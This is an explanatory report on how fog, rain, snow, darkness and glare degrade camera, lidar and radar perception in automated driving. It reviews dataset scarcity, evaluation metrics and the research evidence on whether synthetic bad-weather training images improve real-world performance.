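# Driving perception in uncommon light and weather, and whether synthetic training images help

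## Driving perception and the shortage of rare-condition data

Driving perception is the part of an automated vehicle or driver-assistance system that uses sensor readings to work out where the road runs, what stands or moves on it, and how far away each thing is. Cameras supply most of the readings. Many vehicles add lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Neural networks interpret the readings, and they learn to do this from large collections of example images, most of which show daylight and clear weather. In adverse conditions (fog, rain, snow, darkness, glare and any other light or weather that degrades the readings), the networks often miss objects or misjudge where they are. One proposed remedy is to generate the missing bad-weather images by computer instead of waiting to photograph them. Researchers have pursued this idea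 for most of a decade, with mixed results on real roads.

### Boxes, pixel labels and distances

In object detection, a network takes in an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class name and a confidence score. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) used a confidence threshold of 0.5 and eight classes that matter to a driver: car, truck, bus, bicycle, motorcycle, person, traffic light and stop sign. A lower threshold lets in more false alarms, while a higher one tends to remove distant or half-hidden pedestrians along with the errors. Systems that combine a camera with lidar or radar can also return three-dimensional boxes, which give an object's position and size in metres.

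Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, tracing the outlines of things such as the road, the pavement or a cyclist. Many datasets follow the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes released in 2016. Depth estimation assigns a distance to every pixel. A single photograph doesn't measure distance directly, so the network has to infer it from cues such as perspective and apparent size. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, compared two depth models on clear-weather road scenes. The model given only the photograph placed about 81% of pixels within 25% of the true distance. The model that also received scattered lidar points placed 97% within that range, but it put parts of the sky at 40 to 50 metres. That error matters when adding artificial fog to an image, because fog thickens with distance.

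Most of these networks learn by supervised training. People label a set of images by hand. The network predicts a label for each image, a formula measures how far the prediction is from the hand-made label, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. This process repeats many thousands of times. The network learns to recognize a pedestrian from whatever patterns in the training images help it match the labels, including fine textures and sharp edges that fog or rain can erase.

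A distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on come from a different probability distribution than its training data. Low error on the training images therefore does not guarantee low error on the road. Changes in weather and light are common causes. A new city or a different camera can also cause a shift, which complicates many experiments on bad weather because the foggy test images often come from a different country than the clear training images.

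### How researchers score the output

Both of the usual scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area a prediction and the correct answer share, divided by the area they cover together. For example, suppose the correct box for a car is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, an area of 6,000 pixels, and the network draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes overlap in a region of 80 by 60, or 4,800 pixels. Together they cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200 pixels, so the IoU is 4,800 / 7,200, or about 0.67.

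This counts as a correct detection at an IoU threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.75. For a given threshold and class, precision is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this area over the classes and, in the widely used COCO protocol, over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The misplaced car above counts as a correct detection at four of these thresholds.

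In segmentation, the same ratio applies to pixels. For the class "road", the intersection is the pixels that both the network and the human annotator marked as road, and the union is the pixels that either marked. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) averages this ratio over the classes, so a small, rare class counts as much as the road surface. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) introduced a dataset of 4,006 labelled images taken in fog, darkness, rain and snow. One of the networks trained on it in the paper scored 95.3% on road but 54.0% on riders, with an mIoU of 75.0% across all classes.

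Researchers write these scores as percentages or fractions, so 34% and 0.34 mean the same. Neither score is a probability of driving safely, and scores from different test sets are hard to compare because the classes, labelling rules and scene difficulty differ. As a rough guide, Gohari and colleagues measured an average mAP of 34% for YOLOv8, a detector fast enough to run in a car, across 24 combinations of route and adverse weather or light. A much larger pretrained model reached 56%, which they still consider too low for safety-critical driving.

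### Why the rare conditions are missing

The shortage affects even BDD100K, a large American driving dataset whose makers set out to capture varied conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues manually inspected its 10,000 images with pixel-level labels and found that only 1,346 showed fog, night, rain or snow. Of these, 765 showed snow, 345 night, 213 rain and 23 fog.

*A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) later reported an even lower count for the same segmentation data, with fewer than 100 rainy and fewer than 20 foggy images. The gap for rain is large enough to suggest that the two teams used different criteria to separate rainy scenes from merely wet or grey ones. Both counts show far too few foggy images to train a network. The shortage also depends on the task. About 40% of the images in BDD100K's object-detection set show night, against 3% in the segmentation set, so night images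 are scarce mainly where labels are expensive to produce.

Other datasets have similar gaps. Guo, Kurup and Shah (2018) surveyed 45 public driving datasets in *Is it Safe to Drive?* and found only two in which weather, season, time of day and illumination all varied. Collections have grown since then, but the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) still finds that several widely used benchmarks include night and rain, while fewer document fog, snow, glare or wet-road reflections. For fog, *FogDrive* (2026) lists one real dataset of 101 labelled images, meant only for testing, and about 1,000 foggy images in ACDC.

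The most obvious cause is that these conditions are rare. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) cite a figure of 0.01% for the share of typical North American driving that takes place in thick fog. Even in foggy regions, they add, visibility drops below 50 metres at most 15 times a year. To find bad weather, they drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, mostly in winter conditions, and recorded 1.4 million frames. They labelled every hundredth frame, which gave them about 5,500 clear images, 4,000 with snow or rain, 1,000 with light fog and 1,000 with dense fog.

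In a hypothetical example, a team wants 1,000 images of a condition that accounts for one in every 10,000 hours of driving. The team keeps one frame every ten seconds because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. An hour of the condition then yields 360 images, so the team needs about 2.8 hours of it. To encounter that much by chance, the team must expect to drive about 28,000 hours. One car driven eight hours every day would need nine and a half years and, at an average of 50 kilometres an hour, would cover 1.4 million kilometres.

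A fleet of a hundred cars could do this in five weeks, so a large company could cover the distance. Somebody would still have to find the right 2.8 hours in the recordings, which Assion and colleagues describe as difficult in itself. Those hours might also come from a handful of mornings on a few roads, which would teach a network little about fog elsewhere. If the team took no more than 20 images from any one fog, it would need 50 separate fogs. In a region with 15 a year, that would take more than three years, even if the team caught every one. Teams can shorten the wait by following the forecast, as was done in Switzerland for ACDC. This works for predictable conditions within reach, but less well for a sudden whiteout or a low sun at one particular junction.

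Mohamed and Huang point out that streets typically have fewer vehicles and pedestrians in fog, so each image contains fewer objects to learn from. They don't measure the difference directly, but their own real-fog set gives some indication, with 3,362 labelled objects in 1,140 images, or just under three per image. Cityscapes has about seven people and twelve vehicles per image, according to Guo and colleagues. The comparison is loose because Cityscapes shows mostly busy city streets and uses different labelling rules. Still, a thousand foggy images are likely to contain far fewer training examples than a thousand clear ones, with pedestrians and cyclists the scarcest.

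The images that do exist are hard to label. Fog, darkness or snow can make whole regions of a picture unreadable even to a person. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute errors in BDD100K's labels to annotating these images with the same procedure as clear ones. For ACDC, they drove each route again in good conditions and used satellite positioning to match every bad-weather image with a clear view of the same place. Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the degraded image. They then used the clear view and the original video to fill in or correct the rest, and left blank whatever remained uncertain. This took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for the whole dataset. Boxes are quicker to draw, but the labour still limits what a research group can do. Gohari and colleagues, who call manual annotation of such data prohibitively labour-intensive,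 labelled only 750 of the 156,345 frames from their own drives by hand.

### Synthetic images and the tests they must pass

In this report, a synthetic image is a training image whose weather or light is computer-generated rather than photographed. The main advantage of these images is that they need almost no new labelling. If fog is added to a clear picture and the cars stay where they were, the original bounding boxes still fit. This let Mohamed and Huang produce 270,000 labelled foggy images, compared with the 1,140 real ones they had.

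There are three main ways to make synthetic training images. Hand-built methods apply explicit rules, from simple image filters to physics-based rendering, which computes how light travels through fog, rain or snow. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to change an image's appearance, for example from day to night, so that a second network cannot tell the result from a real image. A diffusion model builds an image by removing noise step by step, often guided by a text description. *FrozenDrive* (2026), for example, uses a diffusion model to generate driving scenes in rare weather as extra training data.

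Claims that synthetic training images help rest on tests of very different strength. A researcher may test the trained model on synthetic weather, on real weather without further training, or on real weather after further training (fine-tuning) on a small set of real bad-weather images. Mohamed and Huang ran all three tests with the same type of detector. They trained one version on clear images from the Waymo Open Dataset, one on the same images with uniform synthetic fog, and one on the same images with synthetic fog of mixed density. The real fog images came from Bijelic and colleagues' recordings. The scores are mean average precision (mAP).

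| Test | No synthetic fog | Uniform synthetic fog | Mixed synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fog, 150 m visibility | 0.264 | 0.319 | 0.319 |
| Real fog, no further training | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| Real fog, after fine-tuning on real fog | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.249 |
| Real fog, after fine-tuning in steps ten times as large | not reported | 0.257 | 0.261 |

Training on synthetic fog improves a model's score on synthetic test images by about a fifth over the clear-weather baseline (the same model trained only on clear daytime data), but the gain vanishes on real fog. The same program generated the synthetic training and test images, so a network could do well by adapting to that program's version of fog, including its mistakes. A good score on synthetic images therefore cannot show that the simulation resembles real weather, and only tests on real images can establish that a remedy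 works on the road.

Synthetic tests can have other uses, but they predict performance in some real conditions much better than in others. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether many segmentation models trained on Cityscapes performed similarly on artificially corrupted images and on the real images in ACDC. The correlation was 0.759 averaged over all corruptions and 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night. The corruptions were generic image filters. Even among models that had never trained on these filters, rankings in artificial fog poorly predicted rankings in real fog, though more careful simulations may do better.

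Testing on real weather without further training shows whether synthetic images can fully replace real ones, and the proper comparison is with the clear-weather baseline. The very low scores in the second row of the table are not due to fog alone, since the Waymo and real-fog images also differ in location and equipment. Testing after fine-tuning on real images shows whether synthetic images still help once a team has some real ones, so the proper comparison is with a model trained on the same real images without the synthetic ones. At the default setting, adding synthetic fog made results slightly worse. This is an example of negative transfer, in which earlier training on one kind of data makes a model worse on another.

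Larger fine-tuning steps turned the loss into a small gain. An older set of synthetic fog images did best at that setting, scoring 0.267. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Mohamed and Huang report the real-only model only at the default step size, and it might have improved with tuning too. They also don't report a model trained first on the clear Waymo images and then on real fog, so it is hard to tell whether the gain came from the synthetic fog or from more pictures of traffic.

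## What fog, rain, snow, darkness and glare do to sensor data

Adverse conditions interfere with the light that cameras and lidars record, whether in the air, on surfaces in the scene, on the lens or inside the sensor. Some of this interference destroys information about the scene, but some only changes how the information looks, and a network can learn to interpret the changed version.

### Fog

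Fog droplets scatter part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, so less of it arrives. They also scatter light from the sky into the camera's line of sight, which lays a pale veil over the picture. Koschmieder's law, which the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder published in 1924, combines the two effects:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would record there in clear air. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through, between 0 and 1. The atmospheric light A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The distance to the object in metres is d. The attenuation coefficient β, measured per metre, sets how quickly the light fades and is larger in denser fog. Most programs that add artificial fog to clear photographs use this formula.

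Visibility is the distance at which a black object's contrast against the horizon falls to a chosen threshold. With the common threshold of 5%, exp(−βd) = 0.05, so visibility is about 3/β. Some papers, including *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), use 2% instead, which gives 3.912/β. The same fog has a visibility about 30% longer under the 2% threshold, which matters when comparing experiments.

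Suppose β is 0.02 per metre, which gives a visibility of about 150 metres at the 5% threshold, and a pedestrian stands on the road 50 metres ahead. The veil adds the same amount of light to the pedestrian and to the road beside them, so the difference in brightness between the two shrinks only by the factor t. This leaves 37% of the original difference at 50 metres, where t is exp(−1), and 14% at 100 metres, where t is exp(−2). Contrast relative to the overall brightness falls faster, because the veil brightens both the pedestrian and the road.

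Fog looks grey because its droplets are large compared with the wavelength of visible light and scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang checked this on more than 2,000 real daytime fog images from two datasets. The average atmospheric light was nearly colourless in both, but on a scale from 0 to 1, its brightness was about 0.64 in one and 0.85 in the other. Two fogs with the same visibility can therefore look quite different in images.

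The formula also assumes uniform fog under even light, which rarely holds at night. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded a white car approaching a set of sensors in an indoor hall with artificial fog and rain. Their brightest night images were the foggy ones, partly because the droplets scattered the car's own lights across much of the frame. By day, the foggy images were the blurriest but also had the highest contrast measured over the whole image, because fog spread the brightness values more widely at that site. Contrast measured over a whole image can therefore be high even when an object has lost contrast with its surroundings.

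### Rain and snow

Raindrops are 0.1 to 10 millimetres across and fall at up to 10 metres per second, according to Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*. A drop at top speed falls 5 centimetres during a 5-millisecond exposure and leaves a streak in the image. Each drop acts as a wide-angle lens with a field of view of about 165 degrees, compared with 70 to 100 for a typical camera. That field often includes a lot of sky, so the streak stands out against dark backgrounds and disappears against light ones.

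Most raindrops are too small or too far away to leave a visible streak. For the camera of one widely used driving dataset, Halder and colleagues calculated that only 1.24% of the drops in heavy rain (50 millimetres per hour) would cover a pixel or more. The others blur together into a haze that weakens light exponentially with distance, as fog does. In their formula, the attenuation coefficient is 0.312 × R^0.67 per kilometre, where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. At 50 millimetres per hour, the coefficient is about 0.0043 per metre, which leaves 65% of the contrast at 100 metres, compared with 14% for the fog in the example above.

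A water drop on the lens or windscreen is much too close to be in focus, so it appears as a smeared patch, and it bends light from elsewhere in the scene into the wrong place. Unlike streaks of falling rain, which change from one frame to the next, a drop on the glass can cover the same part of the view until a wiper or the airflow removes it. Sezgin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a detector's performance worsened as drops accumulated on the windscreen.

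Rain also changes the road. Dry asphalt scatters light in all directions, while a film of water reflects much of it like a mirror. The road looks darker in some places and shows upside-down images of headlights, traffic lights and buildings in others. These reflections can hide painted lines. The effects remain after the rain stops. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) model rain streaks and haze, but they note that their model leaves out major features of a rainy scene, including wetness and reflections.

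As with rain, nearby snowflakes leave blurred marks and distant ones merge into haze. But snowflakes are opaque and bright, and they fall more slowly than raindrops, so they tend to appear as blobs that cover small parts of the scene.

Snow on the ground hides lane markings and kerbs from the camera, even when the air is clear and the image is sharp. Wheel tracks, parked cars and roadside posts still give clues to where the road runs, but the tracks can mislead because earlier drivers may not have kept to the lanes.

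### Darkness and glare

Light arrives in separate photons, and the number that reaches a pixel during an exposure varies at random. If the average is N, the typical variation is about the square root of N. Suppose that by day a pixel showing the road collects an average of 10,000 photons and one showing a pedestrian's coat collects 8,000. The difference of 2,000 is far larger than the random variation of about 100. With a thousandth of the light, the averages are 10 and 8, and each count typically varies by about 3, so comparing one pixel from each surface is a poor guide to which is brighter.

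Averaging over 100 neighbouring pixels reduces photon noise tenfold, so a large shape can remain detectable after its fine detail is lost, but a distant pedestrian may cover fewer than 100 pixels. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but amplifies the photon noise equally, and the sensor's electronics add more noise.

A longer exposure collects more photons but increases motion blur. For example, a cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres per second moves 1 centimetre during a 2-millisecond exposure and 10 centimetres during a 20-millisecond one. If the cyclist is 20 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, those movements cause blur of half a pixel and five pixels respectively. Sezgin and colleagues found that night images were the blurriest in their tests, and suggest that one reason is the camera's automatic use of longer exposures.

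Low sun and oncoming headlights cause the opposite problem. Each pixel can register only a limited amount of light in one exposure. Above that limit it saturates, recording the same maximum value however bright the light is. A pale van and the sky around it may both come out pure white, with no edge between them. A shorter exposure would preserve the edge but make the shaded parts of the road noisy. Cameras can combine several exposures to cover a wider range, but objects may move between exposures.

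Bright sources also affect unsaturated parts of the image through lens flare, in which light scatters and reflects inside the lens and appears as streaks, spots or a general veil. *PaniCar* (2025) lists manufacturing imperfections and microscopic scratches from everyday use among the causes, so flare can differ between two cameras of the same model. Flare also occurs by day, but *ISETHDR* (2024) notes that it is more visible against the dark background of a night scene, where it can hide a pedestrian standing in front of a bright light.

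The veil from flare looks like fog in a photograph, but it depends on the lens and the position of the light source rather than the distance to each object. Haze-removal software may therefore fail on it. In *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a leading haze-removal network introduced inconsistent artefacts into images with veiling glare and lens blur.

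### Lidar and radar

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness does not impair it, but its pulse must cross the weather twice, out and back. In fog, this multiplies the strength of the echo from an object at distance R by exp(−2αR), where α is the lidar counterpart of the camera's β. *FogDrive* defines dense fog as a visibility of 50 metres, which gives an α of 0.06 per metre. The echo from a car 30 metres away then has less than 3% of its clear-air strength, while a camera still receives about 17% of the car's light.

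The droplets also reflect some of the pulse straight back, and many lidars report only the strongest echo. If the fog's echo is stronger than the car's, the lidar reports a point in empty air close to the sensor and no point on the car. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) explains why these false points cluster in some directions. In one real foggy scene, a hill on the left returned strong echoes, and few false points appeared there. On the right, the ground lay open behind a guardrail, so the fog's echo was the strongest and the false points formed a half-circle.

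Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four lidars in a fog chamber and found that at visibilities below 40 metres, none could detect even a highly reflective target beyond 25 metres. Reading several echoes per pulse and adjusting the noise threshold extended the range by only a few metres. Wet targets may have made the results look better than they should. The lidars were older models, but the eye-safety limits that restrict laser power still apply.

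Snowflakes are fewer and larger than fog droplets, so they affect only some lidar beams. In the model from *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022), the strength of an echo depends on the share of the beam an object intercepts, divided by the square of its distance. A flake 5 metres away that intercepts 1% of the beam can therefore return as much light as an equally reflective car 50 metres away that intercepts the other 99%. Spray behind vehicles and condensed exhaust in cold weather can also produce false points.

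Lidar gets fewer real points from a wet road because the water film reflects the pulse forwards, away from the sensor. In Sezgin and colleagues' tests in a hall, the lidar recorded about 14,000 points from the ground in dry conditions, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog.

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog with very little loss. It measures an object's distance and how fast it is approaching or receding. In the same hall, radar detected the car with many points in every condition, but heavy rain produced false detections up to 11 metres away. According to Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, radar's points are sparser than lidar's and outline shapes less completely, radar cannot directly measure sideways motion, and reflections between surfaces create false objects. Radar can often detect something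 ahead without showing clearly what it is.

### Lost and unfamiliar information

Information is lost when different scenes produce the same recording, apart from random noise. If a road with a pedestrian and an empty road yield the same pixels, training cannot teach a network to tell them apart. Information is unfamiliar when the recordings still differ, but in ways that were rare in the training images. More training can improve detection only in this second case. It can also help a network guess what the sensor did not record, such as where a kerb probably lies under snow.

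Fog makes objects look unfamiliar, then gradually erases them from the image as distance increases. In the earlier fog, with β at 0.02, suppose the pedestrian's coat has a clear-air brightness of 0.2 and the road 0.4. A camera that stores brightness in 256 equal steps separates them by 51 steps in clear air, 19 at 50 metres, 7 at 100 metres and less than one at 200 metres. At 50 metres the outline is pale but present, and a network trained on foggy images could learn to use it. Software could also restore the contrast by solving Koschmieder's law for J, but this means dividing by t, which multiplies the noise by 2.7 at 50 metres and by 55 at 200 metres. A camera with finer steps would record the difference at longer distances, though photon noise would remain.

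An image with flare can still contain enough of the scene for a network to use. *FlareX* (2025) shows pictures in which a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind flare, then found them after a second network had removed the flare. The second network worked from the same pictures, so they probably still held traces of the missing objects, though a fully saturated patch would hold none. These are a few selected examples, so they do not show how often this works.

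It is harder to tell from test results why detectors fail in darkness. In the hall tests, a detector trained on BDD100K often missed the car at night, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes, so a general shortage of night images can't explain the failure. The car had its own lights on but no lamp lit it, so much of its shape may not have been visible to the camera. The detector may also have failed because a pitch-dark hall looks unlike the lit streets common in night driving data. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

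Lidar processing can discard information that reached the sensor. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) recorded the full signal from each pulse before the usual step that reduces it to a few peaks. They placed artificial fog in front of parked vehicles 10 to 20 metres away. In the densest fog, the strongest peak came from the real surface for only 11.6% of the beams aimed at the vehicles, and one of the three strongest peaks did for 34.9%. A network that receives only those peaks cannot use the weaker echoes, whatever images or point clouds it trained on. The full signal may preserve some of these echoes, but the team has not yet reported how many a network can recover, and some were too faint to form a peak.

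## Why trained networks fail in rare conditions, and why the failures are hard to predict

A network can miss a car in fog or snow that a person finds easily in the same image. Mohamed and Huang tested two detectors on the same images of real fog, and the one trained on clear weather did far worse than the one trained on real fog. The clear-weather detector therefore missed objects that were detectable in the images, so lost information cannot explain the gap. The gap must come from what a network learns from clear images and how it processes unfamiliar ones.

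### Texture and other shortcuts

Suppose nearly every car in a set of sunny images has a dark shadow beneath it. A network could learn to recognise cars partly by the shadow and would score well on other sunny images. In fog the shadow fades, and the network may miss the car although its shape is still visible. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but fails in some conditions where people will use the network.

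One suspected cause of failure is that networks rely on surface texture as a shortcut, since fog and noise can hide fine texture well before they hide an outline. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* by using a program to repaint training images. It gave each image the textures of a randomly chosen painting but roughly kept the shapes, which made texture a poor guide to what an object was. They trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on ordinary images, repainted images or both. For the night test, all the training images showed daytime. The scores are mAP in percent.

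| Test images | Trained on ordinary images | Trained on repainted images | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Cityscapes, synthetic fog (β = 0.02) | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, real day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Adding the repainted images cut the loss from 17.7 points to 10.1 in synthetic fog, but only from 8.5 to 7.5 at night. The detector trained only on repainted images kept 70% of its daytime score at night, slightly less than the ordinary detector's 72%. Dependence on texture therefore seems to explain little of the failure in real darkness.

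The fog result fits the texture explanation better, but the fog was synthetic. Repainting also varies the colours and contrast of the training images, which could have helped even if texture had nothing to do with the original failure.

### Stored statistics that no longer fit

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep internal signals on a steady scale. During training, such a layer subtracts a signal's mean across a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. On the road, images arrive one at a time, so the layer usually uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training. If the training images were taken in clear weather, the stored values are those of clear-weather images.

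For example, suppose a signal that responds to edges has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training images. Fog weakens the edges, and the signal shrinks to a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. After the layer applies the stored values, the mean is (2 − 5) / 2 = −1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, but later layers were trained on signals with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Many networks then pass on only positive values. A foggy edge would have to be 3.75 standard deviations above the foggy mean to be passed on, so the network would discard almost all of the edges even though the camera recorded them.

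Engineers can check for this fault by recalculating the mean and standard deviation on unlabelled foggy images while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the score recovers, the stored values caused the drop.

Networks that store no such values provide a less direct check. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested two image classifiers on photographs with artificially reduced contrast, an effect similar to uniform fog. The accuracy of ResNet-50, which uses stored statistics, fell from 75.9% on the original photographs to 9.1% at the strongest reduction. The accuracy of BiT, which normalises each image by its own values, fell from 86.2% to 46.2%.

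Mismatched stored statistics cannot have caused BiT's 40-point drop. They may account for some of the difference between the two networks, but BiT was also larger and had first trained on about 300 million images, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training usually starts from random numbers and presents the images in random order, so repeating it produces a different network each time. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines these choices. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, their accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two standard deviations either side of the average span about 15% to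 25%.

The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which copies would cope best with the damaged images, and a copy's score on one kind of damage did not reliably predict its score on another.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out images similar to the training images. This differs from the case where a shortcut improves that score. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so ignoring them would have lowered accuracy on those images. In an underspecified problem, a network that relies on sound cues would score as well as one that relies on fragile cues, so the usual training and testing give no reason to prefer it. For example, if every car in the sunny images has both a shadow and a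 car's outline, a network can use either cue to find the car.

The experiment does more to explain why failures are hard to predict than why they occur. Pixelation lowered the copies' accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, far more than the difference between copies, and all 50 did badly. On ObjectNet, a set of unaltered photographs of household objects in varied positions and settings, the standard deviation in accuracy between copies was only 0.2 points. But two copies gave different answers on an average of 51% of those photographs, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Copies with similar accuracy can therefore make quite different mistakes. These were image classifiers, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is in driving, but it does give a reason to retest a driving network in bad weather after each retraining, even if its clear-weather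 score has not changed.

### Clear-weather networks on ACDC

ACDC, the Swiss bad-weather dataset, allows a test on real roads, with about equal numbers of fog, night, rain and snow images. Sakaridis and colleagues kept the conditions separate, so they recorded the fog images by day, without rain or snow. They used only the parts of each recording where the condition was intense, and took their training and test images from different places. Because the labels use the Cityscapes classes, a network trained on Cityscapes can be tested on ACDC without modification.

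Five networks trained only on Cityscapes gave these results on the ACDC test images, in mIoU (percent):

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| DANet | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |

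HRNet, one of the leading networks of its time, scores 80.4% on Cityscapes. On ACDC it fell to 35.3%, more than eight points below RefineNet, an older design. Choosing between the two by their clear-weather scores would have favored the network that did worse in ACDC's conditions.

The ranking of networks also changes with the condition. DeepLabv3+ scored 12 points higher than its predecessor, DeepLabv2, in fog but 5 points lower at night. So even scores from one adverse condition may not indicate which network will do best in another. The ranking varies by class as well. Across all four conditions, DeepLabv2 scored 44.2% on sky and RefineNet 83.0%, yet DeepLabv2 did better on road, with 71.9% to RefineNet's 66.3%.

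Weather alone did not cause HRNet's 45-point fall, since ACDC also differs from Cityscapes in camera, country and types of road. The comparison between networks is more reliable because all five had the same training and test data, but five networks are too few to establish a general rule about clear-weather scores.

Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that newer networks such as HRNet have enough capacity to overfit Cityscapes by learning details peculiar to that dataset. When the team trained HRNet on Cityscapes and ACDC together, it scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so the design could handle both without losing accuracy in clear weather. The version trained on Cityscapes alone differed by less than one point on Cityscapes but scored nearly 40 points lower on ACDC. A clear-weather test can therefore miss large differences in how networks perform in adverse conditions. This is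 not quite underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, since the two versions had different training data.

### Artificial corruptions and natural changes

Real bad-weather tests are expensive, so many researchers digitally degrade ordinary test images instead. The best-known collection of such images is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. Its images have 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and snow, at five strengths each. D'Amour and colleagues took their pixelated and low-contrast images from it.

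Michaelis and colleagues adapted the same corruptions to object detection. They averaged a detector's score over all 75 combinations of type and strength, then divided by its score on clean images. They asked developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. Faster R-CNN kept 50% of its clean score on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but only 33% on Cityscapes, where its mAP fell from 36.4% to 12.2%. Cityscapes contains many small objects, which may explain the steeper fall.

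The amount of visible change in an image poorly predicted how much it harmed detection. Fog and brightness filters alter nearly every pixel but largely preserve local structure. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, alters far fewer pixels but did much more harm. Across the 15 corruptions, detectors tended to do slightly better on those that changed the pixels more.

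Clean scores predicted corrupted scores fairly well when Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a series of stronger image-processing networks. Its score on COCO rose from 36.3% to 41.3% on clean images and from 18.2% to 23.4% on corrupted ones, and the gap stayed at about 18 points throughout. This is the opposite of the pattern on ACDC, perhaps because these detectors shared most of their design, or because the corruptions were artificial.

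Michaelis and colleagues trained detectors on clear BDD100K images and tested them on real rain and snow to find out whether the benchmark reflects real weather. The standard detector scored 27.8% in clear weather, 27.6% in rain and 23.6% in snow. The 0.2-point loss in rain is weak evidence about heavy rain, because many images labelled "rainy" show only wet roads. Adding repainted training images raised the score by 0.4 points in real rain and 0.6 in real snow, compared with 5 points on the corrupted Cityscapes images. The team takes the consistent direction of these gains as evidence that robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to real ones. But the gains in real weather are so small that training with different random seeds might have produced similar differences.

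Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) doubt that robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to natural shifts, by which they mean new collections of unaltered photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions that included both kinds of change.

They first separated robustness from general accuracy, because a better classifier usually does better on any test. They fitted a curve to ordinary classifiers that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. A classifier's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy the curve predicts. If ordinary classifiers with 90% standard accuracy typically reach 80% on the shifted test, one that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points. It can still do better on the shifted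 test than a weaker classifier, such as one that scores 80% and 75%.

By this measure, most methods that improved results on artificial corruptions gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied image collections, which sometimes added a point or two, but one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the curve.

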